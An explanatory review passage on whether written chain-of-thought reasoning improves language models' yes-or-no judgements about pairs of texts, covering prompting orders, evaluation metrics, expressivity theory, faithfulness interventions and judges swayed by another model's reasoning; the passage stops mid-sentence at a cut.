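# When Written Reasoning Helps a Language Model Judge Pairs of Inputs, and When It Does Not

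## What pair judgements are and how models are asked to make them

A pair judgement classifies the relation between two texts, usually with a yes or no label. Large language models make many of these judgements. Search systems use them to decide which passages answer a query, companies use them to find duplicate records, and AI developers use them to pick the better of two answers. The model can give its verdict (the final label) straight away or first write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought. Generating this reasoning takes time and money, so it matters whether it improves the verdicts.

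In one item from Word-in-Context, a dataset that Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados presented in *WiC* (2018), the task is to judge whether "approach" has the same sense in "Approach a task" and "To approach the city". The correct answer is no, because approaching a task means dealing with it, while approaching a city means coming near it. There are three ways to prompt a model for that answer.

| Order | Instruction that follows the two phrases | A typical output |
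|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Answer yes or no, with no explanation. | No. |
| Reason-first | Give the word's meaning in each phrase, then answer yes or no. | With a task it means "deal with"; with a city it means "come near". No. |
| Answer-first | Answer yes or no, then explain. | No. With a task it means "deal with"; with a city it means "come near". |

Real experiments use similar wordings. In *WiC is Not WSD*, Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026) gave models one prompt that forbids any explanation and another that asks for the word's meaning in each sentence before the label. Both prompts require the label in a fixed format so that a program can find it. Researchers can also show the model what they want by placing a few solved items before the new one (few-shot prompting). Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) did this with the "approach" pair in *Rationale-Augmented Ensembles in Language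 Models*. Their reason-first prompt included handwritten reasoning for each solved item, and their direct prompt contained the same items without the reasoning.

Answer-first prompting is a useful control. Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, point out that an explanation written after the label cannot influence it. In a few-shot prompt, however, the solved examples also contain explanations, which come before the new label and can still shift it, so an answer-first prompt with examples is not quite the same as a direct one.

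### The main families of task

In natural language inference, the task is to decide whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. Given the premise "Children smiling and waving at camera", the hypothesis "There are children present" follows, "The kids are frowning" contradicts the premise, and "They are smiling at their parents" neither follows from it nor contradicts it. In paraphrase detection, the task is to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. For example, "What can one do after MBBS?" and "What do i do after my MBBS?" have the same meaning (MBBS is a medical degree). Wang and colleagues used all of these as examples, alongside the word-sense items.

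In record matching, the two texts are database entries, and the question is whether they refer to the same real-world thing. *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Entity Matching* (2024), by Steiner, Peeters and Bizer, includes a pair of differently worded shop listings for a Jabra Evolve 80 headset, labelled yes, and a pair of listings for Sram bicycle cassettes, one with seven speeds and one with eleven, labelled no. Models sometimes reason about such pairs over several prompts. In an example from *Structured Multi-Step Reasoning for Entity Matching Using Large Language Model* (2025), which compares a Panasonic camera with a Panasonic phone, the model first identifies how the two listings are similar or different, and only the last step asks for yes or no.

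Whether two programs are equivalent is the same kind of question. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) counts two programs as equivalent if they give the same output for every valid input. For example, a program that computes Fibonacci numbers by recursion can be equivalent to one that uses a loop. It adjusts the definition to the type of code, such as by disregarding rounding errors in programs that run on graphics processors. No algorithm can decide equivalence for all possible pairs of programs.

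Three more families come up around search engines and chatbots:

- Query-passage relevance: does a passage about the sleeping habits of cats answer the query "how long do cats sleep"? A reranker is a model that scores many such pairs so that search results can go in order.
- An answer checked against its source: Ye and Durrett show a model asserting that a manga series has 64 chapters, where the text in front of it gives the number 24. The right label is "unsupported".
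- Preference between two answers: a user asks for a one-sentence summary, answer A is a sentence and answer B fills a page. A is better.

Most of these tasks have two labels. Inference usually has three (follows, contradicts, neither), although some datasets have only two. Preference tasks have two, though some also allow a tie. Relevance is often first graded on a scale. In *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking*, Jedidi, Chuang and colleagues (2025) turned human grades into two labels by counting only the top grades as relevant.

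Results on three-way inference are still relevant to yes-or-no judgements, because the input is the same and three labels are easily reduced to two by merging "contradicts" with "neither". The prompts of Wang and colleagues include both formats. In their two-label set, a premise about a man charged with murder does not support the hypothesis that he stabbed the victim, so the answer is no. In their three-label set, a premise doesn't say whether a woman was walking, so the answer is that it is not possible to tell. The size of an effect, however, is harder to carry over from three labels to two. A three-way test also counts confusing "contradicts" with "neither" as an error, and blind guessing scores about 33% rather than 50% when the labels are balanced. If reasoning mostly changes which of those two labels a model chooses, it could lower accuracy on the three-way test but not on the two-way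 one.

The families also differ in how reliable their labels are, which limits what "judging better" can mean. For one group of program pairs, Li and colleagues used software to formally verify that the programs were equivalent. Word-sense labels have no comparable check, so a model can reason to a sensible distinction and still be marked wrong. The people whom Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados asked to label items without a dictionary agreed with the official answer 80% of the time on average. Agreement was 57% on a sample of items that the dataset's makers had removed because the senses were too similar.

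### From tokens to a probability

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. It then picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process on the longer text. The probability of a whole output is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on everything before it. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses these terms to define direct answers and chains of thought. A direct answer contains only the answer's tokens, while a chain of thought is a longer sequence that includes other tokens, so a program has to extract the answer from it.

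For a pair judgement the step that matters is the one where the verdict appears. Suppose the permitted verdicts are "true" and "false". Jedidi and colleagues take the logits of those two tokens, ignore the rest of the vocabulary, and compute

R = exp(z_true) / (exp(z_true) + exp(z_false))

where z_true and z_false are the two logits. With logits of 3 and 1, R comes to about 0.88. The usual rule is to read anything above 0.5 as a yes, but R is also a score, and a reranker can sort passages by it.

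The formula for R is the same whether the model answers directly or reasons first. In a direct answer, the logits depend on the query and the passage. When the model reasons first, they also depend on the reasoning text it has just written, so R becomes a probability given that text. Another run may produce different reasoning and a different R, so some designs sample several reasoning texts and take the most common verdict (voting, or self-consistency).

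### Prompted reasoning and trained thinking

The methods described so far prompt a model to reason. Since late 2024, developers have also trained models to reason at length before they answer, often with an option to turn this off. The difference matters when comparing older and newer studies, because most of the early evidence covers only prompted reasoning.

Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, can have its written reasoning switched on or off. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the developers took a model that already reasoned and trained it further on examples with and without reasoning. In thinking mode, the model writes its reasoning inside a marked block and then answers. To switch thinking off, the software inserts an empty, closed block, and the model has learned to answer directly after it. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026)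 adds that only the flagship models acquired both modes this way, while most of the smaller ones learned them from the flagships.

So a study that finds no benefit from asking a 2022 model to "explain before you answer" has not tested trained thinking. A thinking model with thinking turned off also differs from a model that was never trained to think. The cleanest comparison uses the same model with thinking on and off.

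Even with thinking turned off, a model may still reason in its output. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) used another model to look for explicit inference in the output of three Qwen3 models with thinking turned off. On open-ended questions, over 99% of outputs still contained some. On multiple-choice questions, the share ranged from 37% to 69%, depending on the model. On yes-or-no questions, it was 1% for the smallest model, zero for the middle one and 12% for the largest. Turning thinking off therefore comes close to producing a true direct answer for two-label judgements, but reasoning may be more common when an inference item is presented as three options. Prompts that ask for a direct answer may also fail to prevent reasoning. Two of the six models that Zhou and colleagues tested are versions of DeepSeek-R1 that were trained to reason before answering, and they may still do so when told to leave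 out the explanation.

### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Suppose a model judges 100 pairs of records, of which 20 really match.

| | Model answers yes | Model answers no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records match | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Records differ | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, 16 + 72 out of 100, or 88%. Precision is the share of yes verdicts that are right, 16 out of 24, or 67%. Recall is the share of real matches that the model catches, 16 out of 20, or 80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80), or about 73%. The false positive rate is the share of real non-matches that the model marks as matches, 8 out of 80, or 10%.

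Accuracy can make a model look better than it is when most pairs have the same label. A program that always answered no would score 80% on this table without finding a single match. On Abt-Buy, one of the product datasets that Steiner and colleagues used, the test set has 206 matches and 1,710 non-matches, so the same program would score 89%. They chose F1 for this reason. *EquiBench* has equal numbers of equivalent and inequivalent program pairs, so accuracy works well enough there, and guessing scores 50%.

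Even on a balanced test, overall accuracy can hide a strong bias toward one answer. Zhou and colleagues' models averaged about 75% accuracy on an evenly split word-sense test, with direct prompts and no list of possible meanings. They recognised 94% of the pairs with different senses (a false positive rate of 6%) but only 56% of the pairs with the same sense.

The false positive rate matters most when real matches are rare. If the model in the table, with its false positive rate of 10%, were given 8,000 non-matching pairs instead of 80, it would raise 800 false alarms alongside its 16 correct matches, and its precision would fall to 2%. In such cases people set a limit on the false positive rate, say 1%, raise the threshold on R until the model stays under it, and report the share of true matches the model still catches. This measure is called recall at a fixed false positive rate, and a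 model with high accuracy can score poorly on it.

### What researchers expected in 2022

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), the paper by Wei, Wang and colleagues that made chains of thought popular, offers an intuition about when the method should help. They expect the largest gains when the task is hard and needs several steps of reasoning, the model is large, and the scaling curve is fairly flat, meaning that bigger models do little better on the task when they answer directly. They expect smaller gains when any of these conditions fails.

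Their arithmetic results fit this. On GSM8K, a set of multi-step school maths problems, written reasoning more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models. On problems that need a single operation, it barely changed scores or lowered them. Their tasks were arithmetic, commonsense questions and symbol manipulation. A few have yes-or-no answers, such as whether a coin is still heads up after a series of flips, but none is a pair judgement, which asks about the relation between two texts. The researchers left other kinds of task to future work.

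The three conditions do not give an obvious prediction for pairs. Program equivalence seems likely to benefit from reasoning, since the model has to trace two pieces of code over all possible inputs, while paraphrase seems unlikely to. Word sense is harder to place. It takes only two lookups and a comparison, which suggests little gain, but Zhou and colleagues note that GPT-3 and Chinchilla, both very large models for their time, scored close to chance on it, which is consistent with a flat curve.

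Later evidence supports the condition about the task, at least for prompted reasoning. Sprague and colleagues collected 1,218 comparisons of reasoning with direct answers from 110 papers presented at conferences in 2024. Reasoning added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On other tasks, it raised the average only from 56.1 to 56.8, which they did not consider a victory given the extra computation. Most pair judgements would fall into this last group. However, Commitment Bank, a natural language inference dataset, was among the few exceptions with a large gain.

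## How written reasoning can change a verdict, and experiments that alter it

Averages like these show where reasoning tends to help, but they do not explain how it changes a verdict. Part of the explanation is simple probability. Call the pair of inputs x, the reasoning text r and the verdict y. A reason-first model writes r and then picks y with r already in its context, so the overall probability of a verdict is

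P(y | x) = Σ_r P(r | x) · P(y | x, r)

The sum runs over every reasoning text the model could write. P(r | x) is the chance that the model writes text r about the pair x, and P(y | x, r) is the chance that it gives verdict y after writing that text. The score R from the previous section estimates P(y | x, r) for the text the model wrote.

A model that writes its reasoning first therefore always conditions its verdict on that text, but whether the content of the reasoning r affects the verdict is an empirical question. If P(y | x, r) were the same for every r, the sum would equal that value, and the model would favour the same verdict whatever it wrote.

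Answer-first prompting, the control described earlier, can help show whether putting the text before the verdict matters. If a reason-first prompt beats a direct one but an answer-first prompt does not, the order probably matters, since the reason-first and answer-first prompts both ask for an explanation.

The formula does not guarantee that reasoning works better than a direct answer. A direct prompt puts the model in a different context, with its own probability for each verdict, and the average probability over reasoning texts can be higher or lower than that.

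### Sound reasoning, unsound reasoning and votes

An illustrative example shows how this can go either way. Suppose a model's reasoning about a set of pairs is sound with probability p. After sound text its verdict is right 95% of the time, and after unsound text 30% of the time, so

accuracy = 0.95p + 0.30(1 − p)

Suppose also that the model gets 85% of the same pairs right when it answers directly. Reasoning is then worse than answering directly if p is 0.8 (0.76 + 0.06 = 0.82) and better if p is 0.9 (0.855 + 0.03 = 0.885). The break-even point is a p of about 0.846. The 30% figure is lower than a coin flip would give on a two-label task, as expected if unsound text argues for the wrong label and the model follows it.

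Longer reasoning has more steps that can go wrong. If each step is right 96% of the time, independently of the others, and the model never corrects itself, the probability that every step is right is 0.849 for four steps, just above break-even, and 0.815 for five, which is below it. The higher the direct accuracy, the fewer such errors the model can make before reasoning stops helping.

A text can contain false statements and still lead to the right answer. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model to imitate a stronger model's reasoning on medical exam questions with four options. Its answers improved, but the share of its reasoning steps that a judge model marked as factually wrong rose from 30.6% to 50.3%. Even on questions that the model answered correctly both before and after training, the share rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. In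 the arithmetic above, "sound" therefore has to mean that the text points to the right verdict, even if it contains errors.

Voting changes the arithmetic again. Suppose that on one pair the model's reasoning leads to the right verdict 60% of the time. If it samples five texts, the majority is right with probability

10(0.6³)(0.4²) + 5(0.6⁴)(0.4) + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

On another pair, where a single sample is right 40% of the time, the same vote is right with probability 0.32. In a dataset made up equally of these two pairs, voting would leave average accuracy at 50%. With more samples, accuracy approaches 100% on the first pair and zero on the second. Voting reduces the effect of chance in a single sample, but it makes a wrong verdict more likely where the model's reasoning usually favours the wrong label.

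Voting can also magnify a small change in the underlying samples. In the medical study, the average share of samples with the right answer rose from 71.4% to 76.2% after training, while the accuracy of a 64-sample vote rose from 74.7% to 84.4%. Most of the newly correct votes came from the 196 questions on which the right option had been the runner-up, 123 of which switched to the right answer. With four options, an answer can win with well under half of the votes, but in a two-label judgement it needs more than half.

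### Which comparisons need intermediate steps

A direct answer can also fail because it allows the model too little computation. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers and processes all the tokens in parallel within each layer. A model with 32 layers has 32 rounds of computation for its first output token, however long the input is. Each token it writes becomes part of the input to the next pass, so later computation can build on earlier results.

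In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out which yes-or-no problems an idealised transformer can decide when it writes different amounts of intermediate text.

| Intermediate steps, for an input of length n | What the transformer can decide |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, a class that circuits of fixed depth can solve |
| Proportional to log n | At most the problems that need a logarithmic amount of memory |
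| Proportional to n | Everything that a finite-state machine can decide, and perhaps more |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P, which ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time |

Under widely believed conjectures, a transformer with no intermediate steps cannot simulate every finite-state machine or tell, for every directed graph, whether a path leads from one point to another. Very short reasoning adds little. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem where a logarithmic number of steps would help, and *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) lists the tighter limit that transformers with standard (softmax) attention are still confined to TC⁰ with that many steps.

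*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that longer reasoning lets transformers decide more problems. For any reasonable number of steps r(n) that is at least the input length n, and any ε > 0, transformers with r(n)^(1+ε) steps can decide some problems that transformers with r(n) steps cannot. The proof is by contradiction. If the extra steps added nothing at one level, padding the inputs with blank symbols would carry the same equality up to higher levels, until it contradicted a coarser separation already known to hold. The theorem covers only reasoning at least as long as the input, up to a constant factor, so it does not apply to a three-sentence explanation of two long product records, which is much shorter.

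These results suggest a rough division among pair judgements, with some needing only shallow computation. A transformer can check whether two strings are identical by comparing all the positions at once, and Merrill and Sabharwal describe a component that uses a single inner product to test whether two stored numbers are equal. Matching the brand and model number in two shop listings seems to involve several such checks in parallel, as long as the language model recognises the fields.

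Other comparisons are serial. For example, a model might have to judge whether two long lists of swaps leave a row of cups in the same order. Each swap acts on the result of the one before, so the model has to track a changing state, as a finite-state machine does. Tracing two programs is similar. Some inference problems are also serial. Deciding what follows from a growing set of rules of the form "if A and B, then C" is as hard as any problem in P. But a typical inference item, such as whether children smiling at a camera implies that children are present, has no long chain of rules.

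Word sense and paraphrase have no agreed formal definition, so the theorems don't classify them. A reasonable guess is that the difficulty lies in knowing what the words mean and where annotators draw the line between senses, and that extra serial steps don't provide this knowledge.

In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested small transformers on edit distance, the minimum cost of turning one string into another by inserting, deleting and replacing symbols. The usual method fills in a table of costs for the opening segments of the two strings, and each entry depends on up to three neighbouring ones. Two strings of 20 symbols require 441 entries. The researchers trained some models to write out the table before answering and others to give the distance straight away. Models with only three layers were almost perfect when they wrote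 out the table. Across edit distance and three other tasks, the models that answered straight away mostly scored below 60%, even with more layers, and did worse as the inputs grew.

Edit distance is the closest the theoretical work comes to a pair judgement. The output is a number, but asking whether two strings are within three edits of each other would turn it into a yes-or-no question. The paper's impossibility proofs cover arithmetic, linear equations and a grammar problem, so for edit distance the evidence against direct answers is experimental. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of more serial computation from the effect of more detailed training. The models that wrote out the table had both, because they learned from the correct value of every entry, while the direct models learned only from the final distance.

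The theorems also have little bearing on inputs of ordinary length. They describe what some setting of the model's parameters could compute as inputs grow without limit, and a trained model may fall far short of that. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, calculated that a related bound would guarantee failure for a 7-billion-parameter model only when the prompt reached about 10 to the power of 10^34 tokens.

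Kurtulush then tested whether the same idea holds at practical lengths, using three models and five standard benchmarks, none of which consists of pairs. Reasoning added 54 to 68 percentage points on two sets of maths problems and 0 to 4.6 on two sets of knowledge and science questions. Within a benchmark, direct accuracy also fell as items needed more serial steps, while accuracy with reasoning stayed roughly level. This fits the theory, but sorting the benchmarks into serial and shallow was a matter of judgement. When another model labelled the kind of computation in individual items, its agreement with the original labels was 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect, against a target of 0.7. The models may also have seen some of the science questions in training, which would make answering directly look easier than it is.

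### Cutting, corrupting and replacing the text

Researchers can test whether a model uses its reasoning text by changing the text and keeping the question the same. In the formula, they hold x fixed, choose r themselves and observe the effect on P(y | x, r).

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered the written reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter model in four ways. The reasoning averaged only about four sentences. The results are now dated, and all eight tasks were multiple choice, so they are only indirect evidence about judging pairs.

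In the first experiment, researchers cut off the model's written reasoning after each sentence and asked for the answer. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems. If the answer stays the same after a cut, the model didn't need the missing text to reach it. A changed answer is harder to interpret, because the model nearly always stated its conclusion in the last few sentences, and cutting them may only remove a conclusion that it would have copied.

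The second experiment replaced one sentence of the model's reasoning with a mistaken version and let the model continue from there. One problem asked what share of a population owns at least four televisions, given that 30% own at least one and 24% of those own at least four. The correct answer is 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, found that this was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The question still contained the right number, so the altered reasoning clearly affected the answer. Ranked by sensitivity, the tasks were in almost the same order as in the truncation experiment, with AQuA the most sensitive.

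A third experiment replaced the reasoning with strings of dots. If extra tokens alone produced the benefit, the dots should have helped too, but they did not raise accuracy on any task and slightly lowered it on some. This is evidence against extra computation as the whole explanation for that model. It doesn't rule out that other models could use filler, because this one was not trained to do so. The result also fits the theory, because dots supplied from outside record no intermediate results and the model can process them all in parallel.

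In the last experiment, another model reworded the reasoning and accuracy stayed about the same, so the benefit probably did not come from information hidden in the exact phrasing.

How much a model relied on its written reasoning was a poor predictor of whether the reasoning helped, so showing that the text changes verdicts does not show that it makes them more accurate. The reasoning changed the answer more often on LogiQA, a set of logic questions, than on any other task except AQuA, but it raised accuracy by only one point. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, reasoning lowered accuracy by almost five points, although the model relied on the text more than on four tasks where reasoning helped.

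Models trained to reason at length respond differently when their reasoning is corrupted. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took correct reasoning from nine such models, altered it at five points between 10% and 90% of its length, and had the same model continue from each alteration eight times. The alterations included a wrong step, an invented fact, random characters and a paragraph from Wikipedia. In most cases, the majority of continuations were still correct for nearly all the problems. Early alterations did more damage than late ones, and larger models recovered more often. The models often wrote something like "wait" or "let me check" and then repaired the error. Recovering from irrelevant or misleading insertions sometimes more than tripled the length of the reasoning.

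The earlier arithmetic assumed that a model never corrects itself, but a model that corrects its errors can write more steps without its reasoning becoming less sound. This doesn't show that the text has no effect, because the model makes these corrections by writing more text. The choice of problems also limited what the study could find. The researchers kept only problems that all the models had already solved, so alterations could lower accuracy but had almost no room to raise it.

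Rewording the reasoning unexpectedly lowered accuracy, which it had not done in 2023. It also shortened the reasoning and removed expressions of doubt. But rewording was a larger change than the others, because it rewrote everything up to the chosen point, while most of the alterations changed only one step. Most of the problems were in maths and science. One of the logic tasks, which asks whether an argument is valid, is similar to two-label inference, but the main results don't report it separately.

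For true pair judgements, the simplest way to alter the written reasoning is to remove it. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested this with models that compare two answers. In the main experiments the judges wrote a detailed explanation before the verdict, and in a follow-up they gave only the verdict. Without explanations, judgements generally became less consistent on both easy and hard pairs. The effect on hard pairs varied by model, with Qwen3-30B becoming 52% worse while DeepSeek-V3 held steady or improved. Consistency here meant, for example, that a judge that gave one answer a higher score when rating each separately also preferred it in a direct comparison. A judge can be consistently wrong, so this is weaker evidence than a change in accuracy. Removing the explanation also meant changing the prompt, and an answer-first condition would have helped to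 separate the two effects.

### Finding the point where a verdict settles

Truncation can also show when a model settles on its answer. In the version Jiang and colleagues developed for their medical questions, the model first writes its full reasoning and answer. The researchers then measure the probability of that answer before any reasoning and after each step, up to the tenth, by adding the words "The answer is (" and comparing the logits for A, B, C and D. The verdict "locks" at the first point from which the eventual answer keeps a lead of at least 0.5 in probability at every later point.

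Before the training described earlier, the model gave its eventual answer an average probability of 0.75 with no reasoning, and the verdict settled after an average of 1.35 steps. After training, these averages were 0.64 and 1.69. In the study's main sample, the reasoning averaged 8.8 steps before training and 7.0 after it, so most of the text came after the answer had settled. Some of the reasoning still changed the probabilities. The eventual answer's lowest probability during the reasoning averaged 0.69 before training and 0.49 after it. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the trained model was not simply choosing an answer and then writing reasoning to support it.

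The method would transfer easily to pairs. A researcher could compute R for "yes" and "no" after each step, and a margin of 0.5 would then mean at least 0.75 for the leading label. These measurements cover only four-option questions, so they don't show whether two-label verdicts lock even earlier. The method also tracks the model's final answer, right or wrong, so an early lock is not evidence of accuracy. And it measures what the model would answer if someone stopped it at that point. A later step with different content could still have overturned the verdict, which a researcher could test only by changing that step.

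### Changing the activations instead of the text

Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, edited the activations (the numbers that pass from layer to layer) in 41 models as they made real judgements about which of two answers was better. Copying in activations from a different run began to flip the verdict at a median of 58% of the way through the layers, but a standard method for reading a verdict out of the activations detected it only at 91%. So even within a single pass, the model is already computing its verdict well before the output.

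The researchers also found that activations can contain information that the verdict doesn't reflect. One of their datasets pairs a good answer with a worse one that looks better on the surface. The verdicts of 50 judges matched the human label only 45.6% of the time, while a small classifier trained on the same judges' activations reached 84.6%. Part of the classifier's accuracy comes from a shortcut, because always choosing the shorter answer scores 79.9% on this dataset. After they removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the classifier still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when they shuffled the labels. On another dataset, JudgeBench, the classifier scored 54.8%, barely above the 54.5% that the verdicts reached when averaged over both answer orders.

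A model can therefore give a wrong verdict for reasons other than having too few serial steps. Sometimes it has useful information that doesn't reach the output. Written reasoning might help the model use that information in its verdict, but this experiment did not test that.

Mukherjee and Sitaram separate three claims: that information can be read from the model's activations, that changing the activations changes the verdict, and that the model used that information to reach its verdict. Their experiments support the first two but not the third. Experiments on written reasoning have the same limitation. The text may mention the right consideration, and altering the text may change the verdict, but the model may still have reached its original verdict without using that consideration.

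### Showing a judge someone else's reasoning

Another way to change r is to supply reasoning from a different model. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) did this in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*. One model answered factual or mathematical questions and recorded its reasoning. A judge then saw each question and answer, with or without that reasoning, and had to say "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" if not. The prompt told the judge to write nothing else, so the only written reasoning was normally the answering model's.

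The table shows results for 500 questions from Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Each cell shows the figure without the reasoning, then the figure with it. The pass rate is the share of all answers that the judge accepted. The last two columns show the false positive rate and the recall, calculated from the published figures.

| Answers from | Judge | Pass rate | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
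|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (23.2% right) | Qwen3-8B | 57.8% → 88.0% | 50% → 86% | 84% → 96% |
| Qwen3-8B (23.2% right) | GPT-4o | 44.0% → 41.2% | 30% → 29% | 89% → 83% |
| Qwen3-8B (23.2% right) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% → 18.8% | 29% → 8% | 91% → 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (46.4% right) | Qwen3-8B | 46.6% → 94.2% | 23% → 91% | 74% → 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (46.4% right) | GPT-4o | 52.8% → 91.6% | 17% → 87% | 94% → 97% |
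| DeepSeek-V3.1 (46.4% right) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.8% → 69.8% | 12% → 63% | 92% → 78% |

When given reasoning from the small Qwen3 model, the weak judge accepted nearly every answer, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 became much stricter. Claude rejected most of the wrong answers it had previously accepted, but also many right ones. When given reasoning from the stronger DeepSeek model, all the judges that Tu and colleagues tested accepted far more answers, and GPT-4o's overall agreement with the correct labels fell from 88.0% to 51.6%. Persuasive text for a wrong answer can evidently sway a judge that would have done well without it.

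The same shift can look like an improvement when most answers are right. On GSM8K, where the small Qwen3 model answered 94% of the maths problems correctly, showing its reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy as a judge from 75.2% to 94.6%, but the judge then accepted 99% of the answers. On a balanced set of 70 right and 70 wrong answers to harder maths problems, showing the reasoning lowered the judge's accuracy from 67.9% to 57.9%.

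To find out which features of the text mattered, Tu and colleagues added four true but irrelevant statements to the reasoning, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. They used another set of Natural Questions items, on which 44.8% of the answers were right. When the statements came at the start, Qwen3-8B's pass rate fell from 91.0% with the original reasoning to 61.0%, and GPT-4o's fell from 48.6% to 18.4%. DeepSeek-V3.1's fell from 24.4% to 1.0%, so it rejected almost every correct answer. Putting the same statements at the end usually lowered pass rates less. Qwen3-8B still accepted 86.0% of the answers and GPT-4o accepted 39.2%. Llama3-8B's pass rate hardly changed in either case.

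The researchers then made the inserted statements false, for example by changing 365 days to 100. One false statement lowered the pass rates a little further, to 58.8% for Qwen3-8B and 13.4% for GPT-4o. Making more of the statements false had no steady effect, and GPT-4o accepted 7.8% and 23.4% of the answers in the two most heavily falsified versions. Most of the drop in pass rates had come from the irrelevant but true sentences.

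This is an unusually clean causal test. The question, the answer and therefore the correct label stayed the same, so any systematic change in the pass rate must come from the inserted text. The change is harder to interpret because the prompt asked the judge whether it was sure. An "uncertain" verdict after disordered reasoning may reflect greater caution rather than a conclusion that the answer is wrong.

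A model that fails here may still be able to find errors in reasoning. In *C2-Faith* (2026), which plants one illogical step in an otherwise sound chain, judges' accuracy ranged from 81% to 100% depending on the kind of error. On an older test of finding the first wrong step, von Recum and colleagues report that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 91% on multi-step arithmetic and 64% on word sorting, against 44% and 35% for GPT-4. Those tasks tell the model to look for mistakes, whereas Tu and colleagues asked only about the answer, so the judge had to work out how much the reasoning should count.

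It is uncertain how far this effect carries over to a model that reads its own reasoning. In one check, Qwen3-8B judged each of its answers immediately after giving it, and accepted 61.4%. As a separate judge of the same model's answers, it accepted 61.7% when shown the reasoning and 53.7% when not. So the effect did not depend on the text coming from another model. But in both cases the reasoning had led to the answer under review, so it mostly supported acceptance. Tu and colleagues did not test a judge that reasons for itself about whether to accept an answer, and such a judge can write text that supports either verdict.

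## Prompting experiments on sentence pairs

In a prompting experiment, researchers change only the prompt and do not edit the reasoning the model writes. They compare the model's accuracy with and without written reasoning. Most of the experiments on sentence pairs date from 2022 and 2023, so their results are for models not yet trained to reason at length.

### One inference dataset, three output orders

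Ye and Durrett compared all three output orders on the same pairs. They used e-SNLI, an inference dataset with a human-written explanation for each label. In one pair, the premise is that a person in black is trying to knock down the last bowling pin, and the hypothesis is that the person is a girl. The label is "neither", because not every person is a girl. Each prompt contained 32 solved pairs, and the test set had 250 new ones.

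Two of the four models, OPT and GPT-3, had been trained only to predict text. OpenAI had further trained the other two, InstructGPT and text-davinci-002, to follow instructions. Because accuracy depends on which solved pairs are in the prompt, Ye and Durrett repeated the test with five random sets of pairs for InstructGPT and three for each of the other models. The table gives the average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across sets in brackets.

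| Model | Direct | Reason-first | Answer-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 44.0 (3.8) | 39.3 (7.8) | 43.4 (1.6) |
| GPT-3 | 43.3 (5.7) | 40.4 (4.5) | 48.7 (2.4) |
| InstructGPT | 56.8 (2.0) | 41.8 (2.5) | 59.4 (1.0) |
| text-davinci-002 | 69.1 (2.0) | 75.6 (7.6) | 69.4 (5.0) |

InstructGPT's accuracy fell 15 points to 41.8%, not far above chance (about 33%), when it explained before answering. It rose 2.6 points when the model explained afterwards. Both prompts showed the model explanations, so the harm came from having to base its answer on an explanation it had just written, rather than from seeing explanations.

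The 6.5-point gain for text-davinci-002 is less certain, because reason-first accuracy varied by more than that between sets of examples, and there were only three sets. The differences for OPT and GPT-3 are also small relative to their spread. OpenAI had not disclosed how text-davinci-002 differed from InstructGPT, so the contrast between them cannot be attributed to size, and Ye and Durrett were reluctant to draw conclusions from it.

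They also checked whether each explanation was consistent, meaning that it supported the model's label, and factual, meaning that it agreed with the input. On e-SNLI they scored only consistency, because the explanations often rely on everyday knowledge that the two sentences neither confirm nor contradict. When InstructGPT gave its label before its explanation, 98.8% of explanations were consistent, but only 62.0% of labels were right. Nearly every wrong label therefore came with an explanation that supported it, so a reader could not have used consistency to spot the errors.

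The evidence on factuality comes from two question-answering datasets. On adversarially altered Wikipedia questions, 91.2% of InstructGPT's reason-first explanations were consistent and 79.6% were factual. On a set of synthetic puzzles, 95.2% of its answer-first explanations were consistent but only 51.6% were factual, while its reason-first explanations were factual more often (72.8%) than consistent (64.8%). Factuality was the better guide to whether an answer was right. On the Wikipedia questions, trusting an answer exactly when its reason-first explanation was factual would have been the right call 80.0% of the time. Checking factuality might work better for pairs of product records, where anyone can compare a quoted model number with the listing, than for everyday inference.

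Explanations could still be useful on e-SNLI after the model had answered. Ye and Durrett adjusted the label probabilities with a small linear model:

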